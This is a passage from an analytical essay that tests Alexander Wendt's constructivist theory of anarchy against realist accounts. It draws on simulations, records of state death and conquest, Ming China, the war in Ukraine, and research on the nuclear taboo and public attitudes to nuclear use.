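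A lone cooperator among cheaters therefore scores 9 with each partner while they score 10 with each other, and selection will slowly remove it. If one in twenty of its dealings is with another cooperator, however, its average rises to 10.05, and cooperators start to spread. Cheaters can't spread the same way among tit-for-tat players, because a cheater scores 14 with each of them, while they score 30 with one another.

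Cooperators do even better if a tag lets them recognize cheaters in advance. They can then cheat the cheaters from the first round and score 10 like everyone else, while still scoring 30 with each other, so they never fall behind, even if they are very few. This only works if the tag is hard to fake, so Copeland's worry about deception applies here too. Democracy is a fairly good tag because a government can't easily counterfeit a free press and an opposition that wins elections. It is less reliable as a guide to the future, since a democracy can become a dictatorship.

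Points also don't protect a state against an army. Suppose three neighbouring democracies have ten divisions each and the dictatorship next to them has twenty-five. It could defeat any one of them, but probably not all three together. If the democracies were scattered across a continent, help might arrive too late. Alliances and collective security therefore work best among states that are close together, and Wendt cites Cederman on the importance of territory in securing zones of peace.

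The later model in *Conquest and Regime Change* (2004), by Cederman and Gleditsch, adds regime change to conquest to explain how democracy spread from a few states to about half of them. States change regime under a rule that depends on their surroundings and was fitted to historical data. The model produced a realistic spread of democracy only when it included both regime change and collective security. The elimination of states by conquest was therefore not enough on its own, and much of the spread came from surviving states that changed regime. Cederman had taken a similar view in *Back to Kant* (2002), which interpreted the democratic peace as a learning process that extends over history.

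These simulations show that a minority of cooperators can survive and spread under anarchy if certain conditions hold. They can't show that those conditions held in the real world, or that democracies restrain themselves because of norms rather than because they wouldn't benefit from war with each other. The cooperators survive by discriminating against outsiders and defending each other by force, as a realist would have advised. But Waltz's condition doesn't allow for very long periods of peace inside the cluster while aggressive states remain outside it.

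### Does Wendt concede that anarchy is unstable?

In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), Wendt used Cederman's finding in arguing that anarchy will eventually end. He addresses the objections above and agrees with them on some points.

Wendt defines a world state as a body with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence everywhere. It could be quite small, and it would not need a single ruler or a United Nations army. Countries could keep their own armies, taxes, schools and local politics, but none could decide for itself to go to war. He guessed in 2003 that a world state would take 100 to 200 years to form, and gave the same range in a 2015 talk.

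Two forces drive the process, the growing destructiveness of war and the struggle for recognition. Wendt takes the idea of a struggle for recognition from the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. People and groups want others to acknowledge that they have rights of their own, and they will fight if others refuse.

Wendt does not think the harm caused by war would be enough by itself to make states form a common government. Nuclear deterrence can make a stand-off tolerable, as it did in the Cold War, so states may prefer a stand-off to giving up their sovereignty. They may also not trust each other enough to create a government, even if all of them would be safer under one. This is the assurance problem again, since a state that disarmed first would be open to attack until the others followed.

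Each stage in Wendt's account solves a problem in the one before. In a system of enemies, states either conquer each other or wear each other out until they agree to mutual recognition. In a society of rivals, states still fight limited wars, and people grow less willing to die in them as the wars become more destructive. States then give up war among themselves, but they have no duty to help each other.

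Wendt grants Copeland's argument about domestic change. He writes that even if every state is committed to peace, a revolution in one may produce a rogue state that attacks the others, and a peaceful neighbour might stand by. But if states *A* and *B* live in peace and *C* threatens only *B*, *A* still has reason to help, because *C*'s conquest of *B* would put an aggressor on what used to be a safe border. Wendt cites Cederman for the claim that states which deepen their solidarity in this way will survive better than others and eventually fill the system.

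The result is collective security, or what Wendt had called a Kantian culture, the most peaceful condition described in his 1999 book. By 2003 he thought it too was unstable, because its members stay sovereign. Any of them may leave, arm itself and attack, and nobody has the authority to prevent it. Recognition is also insecure if another state can withdraw it at will, so small states and individuals will keep demanding an enforceable right to recognition.

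Wendt admits that great powers are the main obstacle, because they are strong enough to ignore such demands. He expects that destructive weapons will spread to weaker states and groups, and that smaller countries will unite to balance the strong, so that in the end even a great power will prefer to live under common rules. This is the weakest step in the argument, because a great power might respond to the same dangers by arming more heavily or trying to keep the weapons from spreading, and Wendt gives little reason to think that either would always fail.

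Wendt (2015), in *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, added a moral argument. Democracies hold that those in power should answer to the people they affect, yet an American government can go to war in Iraq without answering to any Iraqi. He thinks this contradiction would unsettle even a peaceful world of democracies only. As evidence that the system is already moving toward a world state, he cited European integration and states' growing habit of asking the United Nations to authorize force. Both examples look weaker now that Britain has left the European Union and Russia has invaded Ukraine without UN authorization.

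Fiammenghi argues that if peace is insecure while any great power is free to use violence without being held accountable, then Wendt has returned to the condition Waltz described and given up his own claim that a shared culture can keep an anarchy peaceful for centuries. Shannon (2005) complains in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* that an inevitable outcome leaves too little to human choice, although Wendt's argument also relies on people making choices. Wendt had tried to answer this objection in advance. He writes that anarchy is still what states make of it at any given moment, and that their choices affect how and how quickly the outcome arrives, but not what it is.

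Fiammenghi is partly right. Wendt now accepts that no culture of anarchy is permanent, partly because states can turn aggressive for domestic reasons. That is a large concession to Waltz and Copeland. But a Kantian culture that kept the peace for 150 years before giving way to a world government would still refute the claim that anarchy forces states to compete. Waltz also expects this instability to eventually return peaceful states to balancing against each other, while Wendt allows for relapses but expects each to end in a further step towards common government.

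A world state also may not be more stable than a community of friends. Wendt thinks it would last if it recognized all its members as equals, but would break up like earlier empires if it ruled by force. But Deutsch found that merged communities kept the peace less well than pluralistic ones, which suggests that a world state would be less stable. Its members would also have to trust whoever controlled its armies.

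## Does the record of conquest and state survival support Wendt?

Realists and Wendt disagree about which states die, when and why, so the historical record should help to choose between them. Neither side quantified its expectations, and Waltz conceded that few states die now. The table sets out what each account of competition implies.

| | Realists | Wendt |
|---|---|---|
| How often states die | Regularly, unless conquest becomes too difficult or costly | Often among enemies, very seldom among rivals or friends |
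| Which states die | Weak states, and states that arm or choose allies badly | States whose right to exist others do not recognize |
| When the death rate changes | When weapons, the distribution of power or the profits of conquest change | When states start or stop recognizing one another |

### Counting dead states

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal compiled the best-known count of state deaths. In *The Return of Conquest?*, Fazal (2022) defines state death as "a state's formal loss of control over foreign policy to another state". From 1816 to 1945, one state disappeared every three years on average, and about a quarter of all states died violently at some point. There were roughly 65 states then, about a third as many as now, so each state's yearly risk was about 0.5%. At that risk, about 60% of states would survive a century, and today's 195 or so states would lose one a year.

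Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found that violent state death virtually ceased after 1945. The exceptions include North Vietnam's takeover of South Vietnam in 1975 and Iraq's seven-month occupation of Kuwait in 1990 and 1991. The American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq also count as violent deaths under her definition, although the United States wanted neither country's land. Most states that have ended since 1945 did so by agreement, as when the two Yemens merged or Czechoslovakia split. A passage from Fazal's book, quoted in the blog post *what's the difference?* (2022), describes such unions and dissolutions as "far outpacing" violent deaths.

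Fazal's findings about which states died are awkward for realists, because she found only a weak link between a state's power and its survival. Location mattered more. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were in particular danger because each rival feared that the other would take the buffer first. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland between 1772 and 1795, and Japan annexed Korea after fighting both China and Russia. Lemke, in *How States Die*, uses a much broader definition of a state and finds that strength is unrelated to death, and that states that won their conflicts did not last longer.

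Realists can fairly say they would expect two rivals to seize the country between them. The finding is a bigger problem for Waltz's argument about selection. A government can't change its country's location the way it can copy a neighbour's army. If states die mainly because of where they are, the survivors won't be better at power politics than the states that died.

Recognition seems to have protected states, as Wendt would expect. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, according to Fazal, African and Asian states that had only commercial agreements with Britain or France were more likely to die than Latin American and Middle Eastern states that hosted British or French embassies and consulates. Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab, and many Indian leaders took these as recognition. But Britain never opened diplomatic missions there, and invasion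 often followed. The sociologist David Strang, whom Wendt cites, compared states from 1415 onwards and found that those that European states recognized as sovereign survived much more often than the rest.

However, Britain may have declined to send an ambassador to Punjab because it already thought of Punjab as a place to conquer. Recognition would then reflect Britain's intentions rather than protect states from conquest. Strang's comparison has the same weakness, since Europeans tended to recognize states that were close to them or hard to defeat.

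Most of the unrecognized states are missing from the usual data. Griffiths (2025) estimates that most quantitative studies covering the nineteenth century include only about a tenth of the states that existed then. Hundreds of others, mostly in Africa and Asia, had largely disappeared by the start of the twentieth century, in what he thinks may be the largest extinction of states in history. Including them would make the fall in state deaths look much steeper and show how little protection unrecognized states had.

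### Whole states and small pieces of land

States can lose land and still survive. Zacher (2001), in *The Territorial Integrity Norm*, argued that states had accepted a rule against changing borders by force. He counted forty territorial conflicts between 1946 and 2000, of which about 30% ended with land changing hands, compared with about 80% in earlier periods going back to 1648. He thought different groups of states had adopted the rule for different reasons. Most of the remaining wars over land came from developing countries' complaints about the borders that colonial powers had left them, and he believed these disputes were "largely coming to an end".

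Scholars who accept that such a norm exists disagree about who upheld it. *Territorial conflicts on the world stage* notes that Zacher emphasized Western liberal democracies, while Malcolm Anderson emphasized the two superpowers. Specialists on Africa tend to credit the leaders of newly independent states, who wanted to keep the borders they had inherited.

Written promises seem to have done little by themselves. In *Territorial Integrity Treaties and Armed Conflict over Territory*, Hensel, Allison and Khanani (2009) used treaties from the past two centuries to measure the strength of the territorial integrity norm. General guarantees of territory were associated with less conflict, but treaties that banned only violent gains were associated with more conflict. The strongest effects came from pressure by other states that had accepted the norm. That fits Wendt's view that a norm works through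 what states expect of one another, although realists would also expect such pressure to matter.

Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, collected more complete data on attempts at conquest and reached a different conclusion. Attempts to conquer whole states became rare, but attempts to take parts of states remained far more common than earlier scholars had thought. Before 1945, governments often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories. Since then, they have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid war, a method known as the fait accompli. They increasingly choose places with few inhabitants and no garrison, which the owner is less likely to fight for.

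Seizing a small territory is still a gamble. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, fewer than two thousand people lived there, and the Argentine government wrongly expected Britain to accept the loss. Altman concludes that the risk of war holds states back, and that conquest declined because war did. If a norm protected territory as such, small seizures should have declined too. According to the Dickey Center's page *Dan Altman* (2026), his book *Taking Territory* extends the data to 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024 and finds the same pattern.

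Altman's findings are a serious problem for Zacher but a much smaller one for Wendt, because rivals in Wendt's Lockean culture may still fight over a province. Wendt adopts the political scientist John Ruggie's distinction between constitutive wars, which decide which states exist, and configurative wars, in which states that accept each other's existence fight over land and advantage. He objects that scholars usually lump the two together by defining a war as any conflict with at least a thousand battle deaths. Constitutive wars have become very rare, while states still fight over land or try to take it without fighting. This is roughly what we would expect in a Lockean culture, though Wendt's remark that borders have "hardened" now looks too strong.

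Altman and Lee (2022) argue in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* that the land's economic value or the ethnicity of its inhabitants usually can't explain why a government would risk war for a few empty hills. Those who seize land often want others to see them do it, and the motive is often an officer's hope of promotion. So conquest still seems to impress some people. Wendt argued that shared ideas determine what counts as success, but the audience here may be a general staff or voters at home, to whom he gives little attention.

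Altman's conclusion leaves open why war itself became less attractive. In *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*, O'Mahoney (2024) notes that as conquest has declined, governments have also almost stopped declaring war, signed fewer peace treaties, and often refused to recognize the results of other states' wars. He thinks a territorial integrity norm doesn't adequately explain these changes, and his title suggests that war's loss of legitimacy does. If he is right, a shared idea still restrains states, but it concerns war more than borders.

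### Wendt's dates

Wendt's periods fit this record badly. He treats the European system as Hobbesian before the Peace of Westphalia in 1648 and Lockean after it, with a Kantian culture in the West since 1945. Fazal's count of one state death every three years falls entirely within the Lockean period. Lists like hers leave out most unrecognized states, so colonial conquest can't account for all of those deaths. European states went on destroying one another for almost three centuries after Wendt says their system became Lockean.

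Fiammenghi reviews those centuries. Although Louis XIV's wars might be explained as part of a slow start to a Lockean culture, historians increasingly describe the eighteenth century as an age of almost unrestricted warfare, in which any balance of power came from rival bids for dominance and owed little to restraint. That century included the War of the Austrian Succession, the Seven Years' War and the partitions of Poland. Fiammenghi finds the Concert of Europe largely compatible with a Lockean culture, but it began in 1815, 167 years after Wendt says that culture emerged.

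Colonial conquest is another exception, and Wendt himself calls colonialism a "Hobbesian process". He again answers that sovereignty protected only recognized states. European powers avoided fighting one another over colonial territory between 1815 and 1914, even while they were conquering most of Africa, which is good evidence that they followed different rules with different peoples. Fiammenghi suggests other reasons for the contrast, such as industry, nationalism and the growth of cities, which made Europeans harder to conquer and more expensive to rule.

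Wendt describes Napoleon and Hitler as "temporary regressions". On his account, a powerful state has a revolution at home, rejects Lockean norms altogether and attacks without limit. Other states then have to act as enemies because it treats them as enemies. They follow Hobbesian norms only to the first degree, under compulsion, and can return to the old rules once the danger has passed. He even suggests that Napoleon may have done some good in the long run by destroying dynastic norms that had become corrupt.

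Fiammenghi objects that these regressions were temporary only because France and Germany lost. Without American intervention, Hitler would probably have won, and the death rate among European states might then have approached 100%. Wendt expects a Lockean culture to last, yet one of its leading members abandoned it after almost three centuries, for domestic reasons that his theory does not cover. It also makes little sense to say that Belgium joined a Hobbesian culture in May 1940, since it was defending itself and had no wish to destroy anyone.

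Some states may also have been peaceful only because they had already taken what they wanted. Britain and Russia conquered enormous empires before they became defenders of the existing order. Prussia was revisionist under Frederick the Great, content with its borders for part of the following century, and revisionist again when Bismarck unified Germany. Fiammenghi argues that if we posit a separate culture for each of these changes, Wendt's theory becomes indistinguishable from Waltz's picture of varied states that occasionally slip into major wars.

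The victors' conduct after the wars is better evidence for Wendt than the wars themselves. In 1945 the victors could have kept most of Western Europe, but they restored its states. The victors of 1815 were less generous. Venice and Genoa did not get their independence back, and several hundred self-governing territories of the old Holy Roman Empire gave way to a German Confederation of 39 members. Fazal finds that about half of the states that died violently after 1816 later returned, and that nationalist resistance was an important predictor of their return. So a dead state's own people may have contributed as much to its revival as the beliefs of other governments did.

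A Lockean culture that began in 1945 would fit the count of state deaths far better. Wendt could accept the later date without giving up his theory, but doing so would weaken his case, because so much else changed in 1945.

The date he does give for the Kantian culture fits reasonably well, since the members of NATO and the European Union have not fought a war against each other. Some cases are awkward, though, because friends in Wendt's sense do not threaten each other with force. Greece and Turkey, both NATO members, nearly fought in 1996 over a pair of uninhabited islets, and Turkish commandos landed on one of them. In January 2025, shortly before returning to the presidency, Donald Trump refused to rule out using force to gain control of Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, another NATO member.

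### Other reasons why states stopped dying

The United States first used nuclear weapons in August 1945, and the fear of nuclear war gives great powers a strong reason to avoid fighting one another. But this can't be the whole explanation, because most pairs of neighbours have no nuclear weapons, and the stronger neighbour could often have conquered the weaker one with little risk of a nuclear response.

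American power explains more of these cases. Fazal, in *State Death*, argues that the United States imposed the norm against conquest on the rest of the world, and that the norm could weaken along with American power. A realist would attribute the norm to the distribution of power. Wendt could reply that dominant states have used their power for many purposes, and that power alone doesn't explain why this one opposed conquest. Fazal attributes this partly to self-interest. By the time Woodrow Wilson proposed mutual guarantees of territory in 1918, the United States had finished its own conquests, including those of Native American lands. After 1945 it was the strongest state and wanted stability. It has applied the norm unevenly. In 2019, for example, it recognized Israel's annexation of the Golan Heights, captured from Syria in 1967.

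*The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), a chapter in Lemke's book, contains a result that fits American protection better than a worldwide norm. Lemke studies only the developing world, where he finds that deaths after 1945 fell not among sovereign states but among what he calls territorial contenders, which control territory much as states do but lack recognition. A norm protecting sovereign states should have produced the opposite pattern. Earlier studies did find a fall among recognized states, and Lemke attributes the difference to his leaving out the developed world. The earlier finding therefore seems to depend heavily on rich countries, many of them American allies. However, Lemke's comparison may rest on few cases, because Europeans recognized few African and Asian states before 1945, and a group that had few deaths to begin with can't show a large decline.

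Conquest may also be less profitable than it once was. A country can now buy oil or grain that it might once have fought for, and nationalist populations are expensive to hold down. In *Does Conquest Pay?*, the political scientist Peter Liberman challenged part of this by showing that conquerors such as Nazi Germany had extracted a great deal from modern industrial economies. Profit also doesn't easily explain the small seizures, since governments that take land of little value don't seem to be calculating profits. They still take the risk of war into account, because they choose places where a war is less likely.

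Fiammenghi also endorses the political scientist Stephen Krasner's objection that powerful states have easier ways than conquest to control weak ones. The Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956 and installed a government it preferred, but claimed no Hungarian land. Vietnam did much the same in Cambodia in 1978, though it claimed a few disputed islands. Hungary and Cambodia both remained on the map. If we counted every state that lost control of its own policy, the decline after 1945 would look smaller.

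Krasner's objection matters a great deal for selection, because an invader can eliminate a kind of government without eliminating the state. In 1956 the Soviet Union ended Hungary's attempt to leave the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, but Hungary survived as a state. The objection doesn't explain why control took this form. The Soviet Union had annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, yet it left Hungary formally independent. It may have found that ruling through a dependent government took fewer resources, or it may have thought that other states would no longer accept annexation.

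Weak and badly run states now survive, whatever made states safer. Fazal cites Boaz Atzili's finding that when borders are secure, the rulers of weak states don't have to defend them. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could concentrate on enriching himself because he didn't need a strong army to protect his frontiers. Ann Hironaka found that outsiders who no longer try to annex a weak neighbour may instead prolong its civil war, as South Africa did in Angola in the 1980s. These findings support Wendt's claim that selection among states weakens once survival becomes easy. They also show that weaker selection can harm the people who live in those states.

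### Realpolitik in Ming China

Nuclear weapons, American predominance and the new rules all arrived within a few years of each other, so it is hard to separate the effects of ideas from those of material conditions in the period after 1945. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston looked for a better test case in *Cultural Realism* (1995), a study of China under the Ming dynasty (1368–1644).

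Johnston first read the Seven Military Classics, the ancient texts from which Chinese officials and officers studied strategy, and found two sets of ideas. In the first, which was Confucian, force was a last resort. In the second, conflict was a constant part of life, the enemy's gain was one's own loss, and violence was an effective way to deal with threats. He called the second the parabellum view, from the Latin saying that whoever wants peace should prepare for war. Its followers preferred attack to defence and defence to accommodation, but they also stressed flexibility, which meant attacking when strong and waiting when weak.

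He then compared these ideas with what Ming officials advised about the Mongols and what the government did. The parabellum view guided policy, and the Confucian language served mostly to justify it. Early Ming emperors sent armies deep into the steppe. After the Mongols captured an emperor in 1449, and as Ming power declined further, the dynasty relied much more on walls and sometimes on trade.

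A realist could have predicted all of this without reading the classics, as Johnston knew. He argued that culture mattered because the same hard realpolitik persisted while China's circumstances changed enormously, from the wars among the ancient Chinese states to Ming rule and, as he argued in later work, to the People's Republic under Mao Zedong. If realpolitik came only from anarchy and the distribution of power, it should have weakened when conditions became safer. He concluded that realpolitik was a set of ideas that each generation taught to the next.

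Johnston's evidence supports Wendt's claim that states can act as realists predict because of what they have learned to believe, but it doesn't rule out anarchy as a cause. Chinese officials may have kept teaching these texts because the northern frontier stayed dangerous, and rulers who ignored them may have fared worse. Johnston also studied the beliefs of only one state, while Wendt's cultures consist of beliefs that states share. To show that the Ming and the Mongols had a Hobbesian culture, we would need evidence that the Mongols held similar ideas and that each side knew the other held them.

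### Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was the first attempt in more than thirty years to conquer an internationally recognized state outright. Fazal's work had identified the danger. In *Tanisha Fazal* (2014), an interview with E-International Relations, she said that Ukraine could be seen as a buffer state between NATO and Russia, and that she was not surprised to see Russia "nibbling" at it. Russia had just taken Crimea with soldiers who wore no insignia. She saw the missing insignia as an attempt to appear to respect international law, which suggests that the norm against conquest still had some influence on a government that was breaking it.

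She also guessed that the West would have reacted much more strongly if Russia had tried to take all of Ukraine. When Russia did try in 2022, Western governments imposed unprecedented sanctions and sent Ukraine weapons. That October, 143 members of the United Nations voted to condemn Russia's claim to have annexed four more Ukrainian regions, and five voted against. We would expect this if states object more to the destruction of a state than to the loss of a province. But the larger invasion also brought a larger Russian army closer to NATO's borders, so realists would have expected a stronger reaction too.

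Condemnation is weak evidence for a norm because it carries little risk. Kenya's ambassador to the United Nations defended inherited borders just before Russia invaded Ukraine, but most of the military aid to Ukraine has come from countries with their own reasons to fear or oppose Russia. No coalition has gone to war to restore Ukraine's borders, as one did for Kuwait. Russia is much stronger than Iraq was, and it has nuclear weapons, which discourage war between great powers but also protected Russia when it seized territory.

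The Russian government had apparently hoped to avoid a long war. According to *A More Perfect Peace*, it planned a fait accompli, as in Georgia in 2008 and Crimea in 2014, winning so quickly that others would be convinced they could not reverse it. Russian airborne troops attacked Hostomel airport outside Kyiv, but Ukraine defeated the plan. Altman's work helps to explain why the plan was so risky. Crimea had fallen with almost no resistance, but this time Russia was attacking a country of some forty million people whose army was ready to fight.

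By August 2026 the war had lasted four and a half years, and Pifer (2026), in *Russia-Ukraine*, was still asking whether it would continue or end in a settlement. Russia occupied part of Ukraine but had lost 4,390 tanks by the end of April, according to a count Pifer cites. Other governments could learn from this that conquering a state brings extremely heavy losses, and that a nuclear power can keep some of the territory it seizes.

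Scholars disagree about how much the norm against conquest has weakened. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) describes it as "crumbling", though it also calls the attempt to take a whole country an outlier. On this view, the greater danger is that Russia will keep some Ukrainian land and that other states will recognize the transfer, which may tempt other powers to try the same. Fazal warned in 2022 that accepting a limited violation might do more damage in the long run than rejecting a major one. Altman doubts that the norm ever did much to prevent small seizures, so on his account less would be lost if it weakened. If he is right, the expense of the war should discourage imitators whatever a peace agreement says about the border.

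Another conquest in these years attracted much less opposition. In September 2023 Azerbaijan took the rest of Nagorno-Karabakh, a breakaway Armenian-populated region that had governed itself for three decades. More than 100,000 people fled, and the region's government dissolved itself. No member of the United Nations had ever recognized it as a state, and almost all regarded the land as Azerbaijan's, so the territorial integrity norm supported Azerbaijan's claim. Wendt would expect an unrecognized state to be conquered in this way, but so would a realist, since Nagorno-Karabakh was small and Russia, which had peacekeepers there, did not defend it.

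## Do states keep to shared rules when breaking them would bring an advantage?

Conquest is a poor test of whether shared ideas restrain states, because it became more dangerous, less profitable and less legitimate at about the same time. Governments' choices about which weapons to use can be a better test. If competitive pressure depends on what states believe, a government should sometimes refuse to use a weapon that would help it win, even when nobody could retaliate. If the pressure comes from anarchy alone, governments should give up only weapons that are of little use to them or that an enemy could use in return.

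As with Upland during its thirty quiet years, we can tell little about why a government keeps to a rule until the gain from breaking it or the danger of keeping it grows.

### Nuclear weapons since 1945

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. The usual explanation is deterrence, the fear that an enemy would strike back with nuclear weapons of its own. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, argued that deterrence cannot explain restraint in wars where the enemy could not strike back this way. For about ten years after 1945, the United States had first a nuclear monopoly and then an overwhelming lead. It later dropped conventional bombs on Vietnam equivalent to dozens of Hiroshima bombs, but no nuclear ones. Britain did not use nuclear weapons in the Falklands, nor did the Soviet Union use them to avoid defeat in Afghanistan.

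States without nuclear weapons also acted as if they expected no nuclear attack. China attacked American forces in Korea, Argentina seized the Falklands from Britain, and Iraq attacked both American forces and Israel in 1991. Sweden and Switzerland had no American promise of protection and could have built nuclear weapons, but neither did. If states always prepared for the worst, small countries would live in constant fear of nuclear attack, and most do not.

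Tannenwald argues that states came to share a taboo, a strong prohibition on something people regard as dangerous and simply not done. The taboo is the belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong, and it helps to explain their non-use. It also led people to put nuclear weapons in a separate category from "conventional" ones and to see restraint as part of being a civilized state. She adds that the taboo can have a permissive effect, because people who concentrate on one kind of weapon may pay less attention to the effects of others. She claims only that the taboo has made nuclear use less likely, not that it explains all or even most of non-use.

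American officials did not want a taboo on using nuclear weapons. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005), Tannenwald quotes Admiral Arthur Radford, the country's most senior military officer, predicting in 1956 that nuclear use "would become accepted throughout the world". The Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, also thought that small nuclear weapons would inevitably become conventional. Protest movements, non-nuclear states and the United Nations opposed treating nuclear weapons as conventional, and their view largely prevailed. Realists expect norms to reflect the interests of the strong, so they have trouble explaining a norm that spread against the wishes of the strongest state. The nuclear stalemate between the superpowers later helped the taboo, but Tannenwald dates that influence to the 1960s, after a tentative taboo had emerged.

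Generals also had practical reasons not to use nuclear weapons. In 1967 JASON, a group of scientists advising the Pentagon, concluded that using them in Vietnam would bring the United States little advantage and might lead Moscow or Beijing to supply some to the other side. Colin Powell, the senior American officer in the 1991 Gulf War, recalled in his memoirs that damaging one Iraqi division spread out in the desert would have taken a considerable number of nuclear weapons. So American governments gave up less by not using them than it seems. Tannenwald answers that such calculations may already reflect the taboo. A president who counts the world's outrage as a reason not to use the bomb does so because other people think its use is wrong, even if he doesn't.

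### What people choose when the bomb would help

In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) report a survey experiment that varied only how useful a nuclear strike would be. They asked a representative sample of Americans about an imaginary al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was working on a nuclear bomb. The United States could destroy it with conventional or nuclear missiles, and about the same number of civilians would die either way. When both strikes had a 90% chance of success, about 19% of respondents preferred the nuclear one. That share rose to about 39% when the conventional strike's chance of success fell to 70%, and to just over half when that chance fell to 45%.

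Most respondents avoided the nuclear option when it brought no benefit, so they had some aversion to it, but many chose it when it offered a better chance of hitting the target. If most had found nuclear use unthinkable, the better odds would hardly have mattered. Those who still objected mostly feared setting a precedent that other states might follow against the United States or its allies. This objection is a calculation about consequences, although it assumes that states take their standards from one another's conduct.

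In July 2015, Sagan and Valentino asked a representative sample of Americans about a harder choice, modelled on the one Harry Truman faced in 1945. Stanford University's *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017) describes the scenario, in which Iran attacks an American warship and Congress declares war. The president can send the army to Tehran and lose about 20,000 more American soldiers, or bomb an Iranian city to force a surrender. Different groups in the sample read about different bombs. The percentages below come from *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* and, for the largest strike, from The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*.

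| Alternative to the ground war | Iranian civilians killed | Respondents who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional bombing | 100,000 | 67% |
| Nuclear strike | 100,000 | 56% |
| Nuclear strike | 2 million | 48% |

The death toll is the same in the first two rows, so the 11-point gap between them reflects a real but small reluctance to use nuclear weapons as such. Two-thirds of respondents would have killed 100,000 civilians by other means, which fits Tannenwald's remark about permissive effects, though it may only mean that they cared little about foreign civilians. Support for the nuclear strike fell by only 8 points when the death toll was twenty times higher. About 60% said they would approve if the president ordered the largest strike, but approval is a weaker test than preference, since people may back a wartime decision they would not have made themselves.

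Support for the nuclear strike fell from a majority to 40.3% when people could also choose a peace deal. *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (Preble, 2017) reports this version, in which 41.1% chose the deal. Under its terms, Iran's supreme leader would lose political power but remain a spiritual leader. Some of the earlier majority had evidently wanted only to avoid the ground war. Those who still chose the strike could have saved the soldiers without killing anyone in the city, so their choice looks more like a wish for retribution than calculation or restraint.

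Charli Carpenter and Alex Montgomery repeated the Iran experiment in 2020 but let people answer in their own words. Most then rejected both the bombing and the ground war, according to UMass Amherst, and suggested negotiation, withdrawal or air attacks on military targets. People who were first asked to think about law and ethics were much less likely to support bombing the city, while those who considered the bombing first were more likely to say that bombing civilians was legal. UMass Amherst also reported a separate survey in which 83% of Americans said that another nuclear strike on a populated area should never be legal. Many Americans evidently accept the norm in general but set it aside when a scenario gives them a strong enough reason.

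*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) presented the Iran choice to 2,957 American adults in the autumn of 2024 and varied the number of American soldiers a nuclear strike would save. When the story did not mention military deaths, about 14% preferred a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians. Support passed 20% when the strike would save 100 soldiers and reached 50% when it would save 40,000. Support was higher in 2015, when 56% chose the same strike to save 20,000 soldiers, but the 2024 participants came from a paid online panel, so the difference does not show that Americans have become more restrained.

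The researchers later gave everyone the same three options: the ground war, a nuclear strike killing 100,000 people and a nuclear strike killing 2 million. Of the people who had first seen only the smaller strike, 32% now chose one of the two strikes, compared with 40% of those who had first seen only the larger one. The researchers had randomly assigned which strike each person saw first, so the 8-point difference comes from what people had seen earlier. Some people who would otherwise have refused to use a nuclear weapon accepted the smaller bomb because they had just been thinking about a worse one. A general who drafts options for a president could have the same effect without intending to.

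In *Kettles of Hawks*, Dill, Sagan and Valentino ran a similar experiment in four countries and found Americans about as willing to use nuclear weapons as the French, less willing than Israelis and more willing than the British. In every country, support rose when nuclear weapons worked better than conventional ones and fell as more civilians died. People may also do less to punish others for breaking the norm than Tannenwald's argument requires. In American and Indian experiments described in Lawfare, respondents supported nuclear use by a friendly country as readily as by their own, at rates between 37% and 54%. None of the imaginary targets had nuclear weapons, so respondents had less reason to fear retaliation.

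A recent experiment favours Tannenwald. Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?* found that the type of weapon affected people's choices even when civilian deaths and the chance of success were the same. Participants liked cyberattacks best and nuclear weapons least, with chemical and biological weapons just above nuclear ones. Calculations about the strike itself can't explain this ranking, but fear of what other states would do afterwards could, since the experimenters did not hold that constant.

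These experiments measure what citizens say about hypothetical wars, while Tannenwald's taboo mainly concerns governments. The United States has since fought a war with Iran without using nuclear weapons. Inkstick's *Why Didn’t US Nukes Force Iran to Capitulate* says this was because using them would have had serious consequences and American survival was never in danger. Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, rejected a demand for unconditional surrender and escalated. Tannenwald had noticed the same pattern in Korea and the Falklands. The taboo could also explain the American restraint, and the war does not show which explanation is right, because a nuclear strike was not attractive enough to test whether the taboo would hold.

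American nuclear planning provides more direct evidence. The United States once denied that the laws of war applied to its nuclear weapons, but later accepted that they do. In *Creeds and Contestation*, Dill and Sagan (2025) find that this acceptance changed its plans, which now take account of the duties to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid excessive harm. But the government also disputes widely accepted interpretations of those duties, partly so that it can keep targets it thinks deterrence requires.

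In Wendt's terms, this supports the second degree of internalization, at which a state complies out of self-interest. In the 1950s the American government was closer to the first degree, since it disliked the norm and other people's objections held it back. Tannenwald says that countries need not have internalized the taboo equally, and some officials may well hold it as a conviction. To show that a government had reached the third degree, we would need records of a war in which its advisers expected a nuclear strike to work, feared neither retaliation nor a bad precedent, and either refused to recommend one or never thought of it. Small, accurate nuclear weapons that killed few civilians would make such a test more likely, because they would remove many of the objections to a strike other than the taboo.

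### Landmines on Russia's borders

Governments have recently faced this kind of test over anti-personnel mines, which explode when someone steps on or near them and keep killing civilians long after a war ends. The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans its members from using, making, storing or transferring these mines. More than 160 states joined, though Russia, China and the United States did not, and no member left for a quarter of a century.

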